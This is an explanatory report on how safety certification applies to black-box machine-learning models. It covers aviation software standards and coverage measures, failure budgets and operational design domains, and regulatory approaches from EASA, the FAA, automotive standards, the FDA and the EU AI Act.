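# Certifying Black-Box Machine-Learning Models for Safety: What Counts as Evidence and What Validation Coverage Can Show

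## How safety certification works and why learned models strain it

Safety certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use. Regulators developed it for systems whose parts engineers had designed individually and could explain. Developers of a machine-learning model instead collect examples and run a training program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and for large models nobody can work them out afterwards, which is why these models are commonly called "black boxes".

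Suppose a developer asks an assessor to approve such a model, reporting that it answered 99% of the test cases correctly and that the tests reached 98% coverage. The wrong answers may be harmless, or they may all fall in the second before a collision. The coverage figure means little until the developer states what it is 98% of. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these problems comes from aircraft software, which authorities have judged by formal standards since 1982.

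### What an authority certifies

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as written assurance from a third party that a product, process or service conforms to specified requirements. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) instead describes certification as an authority scrutinising an argument that evidence about the system justifies certain claims about its safety. Some of that evidence concerns the product, such as test results, and the rest concerns the process used to build it.

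In aviation, the authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The authority first decides, in consultation with the manufacturer, which regulations and special conditions apply. The manufacturer then proposes a "means of compliance", a plan for showing that the aircraft meets them. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies complete aircraft or engines, not software on its own, because many hazards arise from interactions between parts that had seemed separate. Engineers employed by the manufacturers and approved by the FAA do much of the checking.

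Assessors distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether the product meets its requirements or, as *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) puts it, "are we building the system right?" Validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. Suppose a specification has a car brake 30 metres from an obstacle. If the car does so every time, the software passes verification, but if 30 metres is too late, the specification fails validation. In the aviation incident reports that Rushby reviewed, essentially all the flight-software failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors.

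In certification, validation means checking that the requirements are right, but a machine-learning "validation set" is data used to check a model while developers tune its training settings. The shared word misleads people. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a network to find airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. They divided 500 simulator images into 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. The network scored above 99% on the validation images but did worse at first on the test images. The team traced the failures to thin training data for some conditions and to badly drawn labels, fixed both, and repeated the cycle until the network passed. Validation accuracy is therefore a by-product of development and is not evidence that the requirements are right. Test accuracy gradually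 becomes a by-product of development too if developers keep going back to the same test images.

### How DO-178C handles ordinary software

Developers of aircraft software usually show compliance by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in December 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance, but not the only one. The European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

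The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to D, for software whose failure would have minor effects. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B and 63 at Level C.

Engineers start from high-level requirements for the software, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers then write tests from the requirements, not from the code, and reviewers confirm that every requirement has tests for both normal and abnormal inputs. The team waits until after this review to measure structural coverage, the share of the program's internal parts that those tests exercised.

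If the tests leave some code unexercised, someone has to explain why. The testers may have missed a case, nobody may have written down a requirement, or the code may do something nobody asked for. The engineers may not simply write a test that runs the missed line. Hayhurst and colleagues, who wrote for the previous edition of the standard, explain that a tester who starts from the code tends to accept its output as correct and will never discover a requirement that the programmers forgot to implement.

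The coverage requirement gets stricter from Level C to Level A. At all three levels, the tests must execute every statement. At Levels A and B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Only Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take an invented requirement for ground spoilers, the panels that kill a wing's lift after landing. They should extend when there is weight on the wheels (A) and either the pilot has pulled a lever (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). In code this is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

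| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: lever pulled | C: wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | stay in |
| 2 | true | true | false | extend |
| 3 | true | false | true | extend |
| 4 | false | true | false | stay in |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, and their results differ, so the lever affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the spinning wheels, and tests 2 and 4 for the weight on the wheels. With only tests 1, 2 and 4, every statement would have run and the decision would have come out both true and false, but a program that ignored the spinning wheels would still have passed. The MC/DC analysis reveals that gap, and the testers then go back to the requirements.

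Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions from five Level A systems. Four in five expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests.

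### What the coverage figure leaves out

Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". All four spoiler tests still pass, and they still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the spoilers would extend in the air whenever the wheels were spinning, as they are just after take-off. Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar example, in which an output should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program with its threshold thousands of units too high would pass both. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 would catch the error, but MC/DC does not require them.

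So a program with 100% structural coverage can still contain a dangerous fault. Full coverage is evidence that the tests exercised every part of the program's logic. Holloway uses this distinction to sort the standard's objectives. Compliance of the finished code with its requirements belongs to the main argument that the software is correct, whereas statement coverage belongs to a separate argument about how much confidence the main one deserves. Software can be correct even if the tests skipped a few statements.

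The figure also gives no failure rate, because it includes neither hours of operation nor how often each situation arises. Aviation rules tie catastrophic failures to a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, yet the software objectives are all about correctness, and the stricter levels just require more objectives. Rushby calls this a conundrum. Nobody measures the one-in-a-billion probability. In reply to an objection from Airbus, EASA confirmed that for development errors it translates the target "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process.

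Rushby's way of connecting the two is to treat the evidence as bearing on the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software does not fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect).

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last term to 1 and relies entirely on the development evidence, which would mean a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection. Rushby doubts the chance is that low. Based on incidents up to 2011, the real failure rate might be one in ten million hours or worse. If the heavy testing of whole aircraft reduces the last term to one in a thousand, Level A work may deliver only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of imperfection. Rushby admits the calculation is simplified, and its inputs are guesses, but it shows how much of the safety of conventional software may come from evidence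 other than the coverage objectives.

### Where a neural network breaks the scheme

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a value on. DO-178C relies on tracing each line of code to a requirement. An individual weight cannot be traced this way, because training sets it together with thousands or billions of others to reduce the error on the training examples. Requirements can therefore be traced only to the network as a whole. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an EASA study: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

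The same paper goes too far when it then treats networks as non-deterministic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from aircraft and avionics companies, points out that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Once training has ended and the weights are frozen, the network is a fixed calculation, though some systems deliberately add randomness. Tests can therefore be repeated, but a correct answer on one picture still guarantees little about a slightly different one.

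Learned models also change what a specification contains. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote the requirements for their sign detector in ordinary prose. It had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision above 95%. None of the written requirements defines what arrangement of pixels makes a sign. The training pictures define that, so the team treated them as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. On this view, the badly drawn labels they found were errors in the specification. Tambon and colleagues conclude more generally that specification now has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

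Structural coverage is the least informative measure when applied to a neural network. The program that runs a network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, with few branches for a test to miss, and every input passes through all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. In ordinary software, code that the tests never ran is worth investigating because it often contains unintended behaviour. A network's unintended behaviour comes from combinations of inputs that nobody tried, and these run through the same code as every other input. Researchers have proposed alternative criteria that count patterns of activity among a network's units.

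Rushby lists three purposes that MC/DC can serve: thorough testing, requirements detailed enough to match the branches of the code, and the discovery of unreachable code. A measure that replaces MC/DC might achieve only the first. Because the standard does not explain the intent behind most objectives, the applicant and the authority can disagree about whether that is good enough.

How much a learned model strains certification depends on the assurance level. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a sign reader that only assists the pilot could meet all the Level D objectives they examined. At Level C and above, they found gaps that current practice does not fill.

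### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a model a "black box" in two situations. The developer may withhold the weights, so that the assessor can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Or the assessor may have all the weights but be unable to tell from them why the model produces a given output.

When a developer withholds a network's weights, outside assessors cannot measure anything inside it, which rules out most mathematical proof. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes this as an insurmountable barrier to formal verification of proprietary models, and for outside assessors it is. The barrier is commercial, so the developer could still run the proof, or a regulator could make access a condition of approval. Aviation authorities already have similar power. Applicants who follow the FAA circular must provide, on request, any development data listed in DO-178C. The section headings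 in FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) show that the list includes source code and parameter files, where a network's weights would naturally go.

If reviewers cannot interpret a model's weights, they cannot inspect its logic line by line, trace that logic to requirements, or argue that the model is right for the right reasons. Proof is still possible, because a solver can work with the weights as numbers without interpreting them. Katz and colleagues, cited in *Bounding the Black Box*, proved safety properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network this way, though the computation such proofs require grows steeply with the size of the network.

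If there are few enough possible inputs, an assessor can instead check the model's answer to every one, which in principle requires no access to the weights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents an exhaustive check of this kind as a form of evidence that no ordinary test set can provide.

An applicant with a learned model can draw on six kinds of evidence. How much each kind should count towards an authority's approval, its "certification credit", is disputed.

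| Evidence | What it consists of | With weights withheld | With weights open but unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of the network's parts, or of the operating conditions, that tests reached | Operating conditions only | Both |
| Statistical tests | Failures counted over a sample of cases that resembles real use | Possible | Possible |
| Proofs | A demonstration that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output | Only by checking every input | Possible, at a cost that grows with the network |
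| Data and process records | Where the examples came from, who checked them, how training ran | Only what the developer discloses | Possible |
| Monitors | A separate component that checks the model or its inputs during use and can switch to a fallback | Possible from inputs and outputs | Possible, including checks on internal activity |
| Experience in use | Hours of operation and the failures that occurred in them | Possible | Possible |

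## Stating the claim: which failures, how rare, under which conditions

No test can confirm or refute "the model is safe", because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure. Evidence could refute a more specific claim about a car's emergency braking camera, such as "On divided highways, in daylight, in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour and at speeds up to 110 km/h, the car will fail to brake for a stopped vehicle less than once in ten million hours." To write such a claim, the developer has to list the hazards, decide which wrong outputs lead to them, agree on a failure budget (the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed), describe the operating conditions, and state which of the camera's errors the rest of the car will catch.

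### From hazards to dangerous outputs

Aircraft engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they ask, for each function of the aircraft, what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on aircraft system safety, tells them to do this early in the design and to grade each failure by its effect on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else at risk.

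*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A flight management computer combines the estimates. The team identified two aircraft-level failures, no steering and wrong steering, and classed both as catastrophic.

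Paul and colleagues then worked down to the networks. A network might give a wrong position because the image is noisy or tilted, or give no position because a filter has rejected an unfamiliar image. Wrong answers to ordinary images were harder to classify, since engineers expect every network to produce some. They decided to count these as failures whenever they could contribute to a higher-level failure. That seems right, because an expected error can still take the aircraft off the runway.

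Hazard lists can miss failures. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, revisits an earlier assessment of a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The earlier analysts treated a missed sign as a loss of the alert function. Pai separates the two, because the system can miss a sign while all its equipment is working.

Many wrong outputs are harmless. If an automatic braking system mistakes a van for a lorry, the car still brakes. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a missed car counts as hazardous only if it lies within a marked region of the image. Average accuracy therefore does not measure the rate of dangerous failures, since two models can both be 99.9% accurate when one confuses vans with lorries and the other overlooks pedestrians.

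An average can also hide poor performance in one condition. The runway network that Paul and colleagues used had a mean squared error between 2.7 and 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images, but 15.7 at night. The average over all the test images is about 6.4, which is well above the daytime errors and less than half the error at night.

### The aviation scale

The FAA ties the allowed rate of each failure to its severity:

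| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

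The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, as the FAA recounts, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They set a limit of one severe accident per ten million flight hours for all such faults. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

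The FAA has kept these values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. It also warns against relying on the numbers alone. A calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure.

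That rule affects how much an applicant can expect the rest of the system to catch. In the runway design, the flight management computer must raise an alert when all three networks disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But if the networks learned from the same images, they may all make the same mistake and agree, so no alert would sound. Applicants may also count on the pilots to correct a failure, provided this takes no exceptional skill or strength, but they have to consider what happens if the pilots react late or not at all.

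### Writing down the conditions

Aircraft software has no numerical failure budget, but Pai expects authorities to require one for learned components. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so the chance in its failure probability comes from the inputs:

P(failure) = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the model gets wrong,

where P(x) is how often that input turns up in use. For a safety claim, the sum should include only the dangerous errors. The failure rate can therefore rise when the weather changes, even though the model has not, so a budget means little without a statement of the conditions.

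That statement is the operational design domain (ODD). Car makers use the term for the conditions in which the whole vehicle should work. EASA calls those the "operational domain" and reserves "ODD" for the learned component, whose description has to be detailed enough to guide the collection of data. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose writing it as a table. A few rows for the braking camera, with invented values, might look like this:

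| Attribute | Included or excluded | Range | Expected distribution | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Included | Divided highway | All driving | Map |
| Speed | Included | 0–110 km/h | 70% of hours above 80 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | Included | 0–5 mm/h | Above zero in 8% of hours | Rain sensor |
| Visibility | Excluded | Below 150 m | None | Camera |

"Included" covers every combination of the included values, so this camera has to work at 110 km/h in the heaviest permitted rain. Any attribute missing from the table, such as low sun, is assumed to make no difference, and the developer has to check that assumption later.

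An ODD can also be too vague to test. The requirements for Dmitriev and colleagues' airport-sign detector specified normal light and clear visibility. Assessors could disagree about whether dusk is normal light, and after an accident at dusk the developer could say that the system had been outside its ODD. Defining normal light as a range in lux would remove this ambiguity.

The expected distribution matters when someone divides the budget between conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes multiplying the failure rate in each condition by its exposure weight, the share of use in which the condition occurs, and keeping the sum within the budget. If heavy rain made up 1% of driving, a model could fail in heavy rain at almost a hundred times the budgeted rate and still pass, as long as it hardly ever failed otherwise. The FAA is stricter. If a failure matters only in one phase of flight,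 the applicant has to meet the limit in that phase and may not average the risk over the whole flight. If the aircraft is designed to handle a condition, such as flying on instruments in cloud, the applicant should usually assume that the condition is present.

### Absolute and comparative budgets

An assessor can compare an absolute claim, such as at most one failure in ten million hours, with the system's own record. For a comparative claim, such as "safer than a careful human driver", the assessor also needs a failure rate for human drivers, which is uncertain too.

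*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) starts from a human record of one severe accident in about 130,000 hours. To match that record in highway driving, the car's perception system would have to make severe misses less than about once in 10,000 hours. Misses can be more frequent than accidents because a miss does harm only when the traffic is dangerous at that moment. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives an absolute limit for road vehicles of one failure in 100 million driving hours. That is nearly 800 times lower than the human accident rate, although the two figures count different events.

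A comparative budget may need far less driving to test, but the human and automated records must cover similar driving. Suppose an automated car that uses only motorways has one severe accident in 150,000 hours. That is better than the human average of one in 130,000, but if human drivers on motorways have only one in 300,000, the car is twice as dangerous as the drivers it replaces. The two records must also cover the same weather and use the same definition of a severe accident. If the benchmark is a "careful" human driver, that term needs a definition too, because the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Excluding them makes the target harder to meet, and the accident records may not contain enough detail to do it.

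### From failures per hour to errors per decision

Authorities set budgets per hour, whereas developers usually measure errors per decision. A classifier that is 99.9% accurate and runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour and gets 36 of them wrong. If every error is dangerous and the budget is one in a billion per hour, the allowed error rate is

10⁻⁹ ÷ 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per decision,

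or one error in 36 trillion decisions. The classifier errs 36 billion times too often.

Error rates per hour and per image are easy to mix up. The braking example in *Bounding the Black Box* sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but passes the model if its probability of error per altered image is below 10⁻⁹. At ten images a second, a model that barely passed this test could still make an error about every 28,000 hours.

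Few systems cause harm after one wrong frame. In the stopped-car scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the software stops tracking the car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. A simpler case is a system that causes harm only after five consecutive errors. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. This is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, so the 99.9% classifier would easily meet the budget.

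But errors on successive frames are not independent. If low sun hides a car in one frame, it will probably still hide it a tenth of a second later. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the same point about robots: an unsafe region that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. Let *c* be the chance that one error is followed by another. The number of runs of five or more errors per hour is then 36 × (1 − *c*) × *c*⁴. The classifier is 99.9% accurate in every row below:

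| Chance that an error is followed by another | Runs of five or more errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | One in 28 billion hours |
| 10% | One in about 310 hours |
| 50% | 1.1 per hour |
| 90% | 2.4 per hour |

Simulations also support this. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated an automated car following another vehicle and varied how often the car detected that vehicle. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

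Pai works through the conversion for the no-entry signs. A missed alert is a minor failure, and the budget for missing a sign is 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The camera takes twelve images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses seven or more and the sign goes unconfirmed is about 5 in 100,000, which is within the budget. But if the misses occurred together, for example because a dirty sign spoiled all twelve images, the system could miss up to one sign in ten, 500 times the budget.

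*The missing link* (2021) has developers state a formula for how errors on single frames combine into a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between conditions, so a developer who has justified one for clear weather still has to justify one for rain.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer records three dangerous failures in 10,000 hours of testing and then announces a failure budget of one in 1,000 hours. The system passes, but it would have passed whatever the result, because the developer would have chosen a budget to fit. The same problem arises when a developer changes the operational design domain (ODD) after seeing the results. A developer may remove heavy rain from the ODD after a bad test, but the system must then not be used in heavy rain, and the narrower claim needs fresh tests.

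*Bounding the Black Box* proposes that the authority publicly fix the acceptable failure rate before testing begins, and compares this rate to a speed limit. Drivers who keep to the limit still have accidents, and society tolerates some of them in exchange for faster travel. The paper does not specify how the authority should choose the rate.

Testing cannot establish what failure rate is acceptable. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year, a limit of one failure to brake in ten million hours allows 30 failures a year. Good tests can show that the number is unlikely to be higher, but whether 30 is acceptable depends on how many crashes the system prevents, who is hurt, and whether those people agreed to the risk. Existing limits also reflect such judgements. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* reports that, for workers in large industrial plants, Britain tolerates an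 annual risk of death of at most one in a thousand and aims for one in a million.

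## What regulators ask for, and what data and process records show

Regulators of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices let developers choose most of the measures and thresholds for learned models. As of December 2026, none of the regulators' main rules for these models sets a percentage of operating conditions that tests must cover, and hardly any set a maximum failure rate for the model itself. The developer justifies its choices to the assessor and supplies records of the data and training. Much of the assessor's evidence is therefore about how the developer built the model, which may or may not reveal much about how it will behave.

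### EASA's objectives

European aviation has the most detailed proposals, though none is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It took comments until March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the first proposal's general rules to particular parts of aviation.

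EASA gives the technical detail in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses it as the basis for the new rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with no human present and models that learn by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

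Both issues rely on "learning assurance", which EASA defines as planned actions to show that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data. Issue 02 turns this into numbered objectives, three of which directly concern coverage.

For the operational design domain (ODD), EASA asks the applicant to "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD", including sensor features such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. EASA expects experts on the system and on the model to review the list's "correctness and completeness". The main evidence that the list is complete is then that these experts could not think of anything to add. Numerical methods can show whether the data reach every part of the listed ODD, but not whether the list omits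 a condition such as low sun.

EASA lets the applicant make the model's operational design domain (ODD) narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates, so that the model only has to work where it performs well. The applicant must then write requirements for detecting inputs outside the ODD.

EASA wants requirements on "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets". A complete data set includes every condition in the ODD, while a representative one includes them in the proportions found in real use. These goals can conflict. If heavy rain makes up 1% of driving, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only about 100 rainy ones, spread over every speed and type of road. Adding 2,000 more rainy images lets the developer test the model in rain more thoroughly, but the average error then no longer estimates the error in use unless the developer reweights the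 images. EASA also allows synthetic images to fill gaps, but these help only if simulated rain affects the network in the same way as real rain, which the developer has to show separately.

The objective on generalisation, meaning performance on inputs the model has not seen, calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. Such a bound has the form

error rate in use ≤ error rate on the data + a margin,

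and holds at a stated level of confidence. Suppose a network gets 10 out of 10,000 fresh, independent test images wrong. Its measured error rate is 0.1%, and the assessor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.17%. Bounds calculated from the training data instead have to allow for the network's ability to memorise its examples, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful.

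For a network that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, with every error dangerous, even a 0.17% bound allows a failure rate about six million times aviation's limit for major failures. The bound also holds only if the test images resemble those the network processes in use. A developer can therefore meet the objective with a valid bound that shows very little about safety.

Werner and colleagues find that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about the model. EASA commissioned a research project (May 2022 to May 2024) to identify concrete ways of meeting the main objectives.

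### Limits on what EASA will accept

Until the rules are final, EASA can approve learned models through special conditions, which it attaches to individual projects. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is one of these. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none in components at assurance levels A or B. The model must not keep learning in service.

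In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track their processing. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks from such uses however well they performed in tests. EASA is less strict and asks for explanations suited to each audience. Pilots need to know when to trust an output, and engineers need enough detail to investigate errors. Where engineers cannot explain the model fully, EASA expects extra safety measures. Accepting some unexplained behaviour is easier to defend at Level D than at Level A, which is one reason for the limit on assurance levels.

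According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the opening chapters of EASA's draft Issue 03, the agency proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step if the applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. An applicant would need good evidence of the safety benefit, since overestimating it would reduce scrutiny of the system.

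### The joint standard and its W-shaped process

European and American industry committees have been writing a standard for learned models since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave the joint committee's target for publication as June 2026. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in the second half of 2025, also expected it in mid-2026. The standard missed that date, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply without them.

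Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. They divide the requirements into smaller ones down the left side until they can build the parts, then test the parts and finally the assembled system up the right side. The draft adds a V for the learned component, making a W. In the first V, the team writes the component's requirements, collects and checks the data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second, they implement the model in aircraft software or hardware and verify it again.

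This second round is needed because the conversion can change the model's answers, for instance if the aircraft's processor stores numbers less precisely than the training computer. DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the model, so at Level C the tests need statement coverage, meaning they must execute every statement in the program, and a single input may achieve this.

The first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples, do not change in use and need no more than Level C. It would not cover the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, because that system's failures could be catastrophic. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first American ballot, and its members have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

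### The FAA's objection

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. An applicant describes the model, its operational design domain (ODD), its training data and its test results, and the applicant and the FAA record an agreed means of compliance in an "issue paper". The agency has approved one for a Level D network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

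Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on the development process rather than on the deployed model. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. The examples below are invented, for a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline:

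| Characteristic | What it describes | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Estimates are within 30 cm of the surveyed position |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | In fog, which the ODD excludes, the network gives no estimate |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error when the model makes predictions | The average error on new landings is at most 40 cm |
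| Level of confidence | How good the model's calculation is, in statistical terms | The developer is 95% confident of the average error above |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Brightening the image by 10% moves the estimate by at most 5 cm |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | The data include every permitted type of runway surface |

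The committee answered some of these concerns in its presentation. Applicants still have to assess the hazards of the whole system and provide more evidence when a failure would be more severe, and system-level requirements guide the model's performance. One slide also describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which is true only if the thresholds separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

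The FAA is right that a development record cannot replace measurements of the finished model, because a team could follow every step correctly and still produce a network that performs badly at night. But an assessor needs the record to judge whether the measurements can be trusted. The measurements alone don't show whether the test images were also in the training set, or whether the developer tried forty models on the same images and reported the best.

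The FAA's list has gaps too. It counts behaviour as unintended only when it happens outside the ODD, but a network can also fail on an unusual combination of permitted conditions. A good average could hide such a failure in the expected error. None of the six items is a rate of dangerous failures per flight hour, so the applicant still has to derive one.

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for the FAA, also combines the two kinds of evidence. It lists records of requirements, data, training choices and verification alongside the model's measured performance, but does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

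### Cars

Standards for automated driving leave the acceptable failure rate largely to the manufacturer. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It lists topics the safety case must address but sets no pass mark. ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. Developers examine known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. They must also set a criterion for acceptable risk and a target for testing. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on data, training and the safety argument for AI in road vehicles.

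Binding rules are a little more specific. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. For a car cutting in ahead, one of its models assumes that this driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Assessors can use this model to work out which collisions the system should avoid. Even if the system avoids them all in tests, the results don't show how often it will fail on the road.

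In January 2026 a UN working party put forward a broader regulation on automated driving for a vote that June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring in use. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical risk budget. It suggests one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but lets the manufacturer justify another measure. The figure applies to the whole vehicle, so the developer has to work out what it means for a component such as a camera or a neural network.

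### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses medical devices. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommends test data independent of the development data, for example from different hospitals. It also asks for confidence intervals and for separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity and other relevant factors, such as the scanning equipment used. It sets no single accuracy threshold for all devices.

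The thresholds depend on the device. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. The targets for the main trial, set in advance, were to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. The system detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, so it missed about one in eight patients with the disease. That miss rate would be unacceptable in a braking system, but here a miss usually delays treatment, and some of these patients might otherwise have had no eye examination.

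Results for small subgroups are weak evidence. If a trial includes 20 patients with the disease from one subgroup and the system finds all 20, it could still miss more than one in ten such patients in wider use.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Aircraft and cars follow their own sectors' rules, and the European institutions have to incorporate the Act's requirements into those rules.

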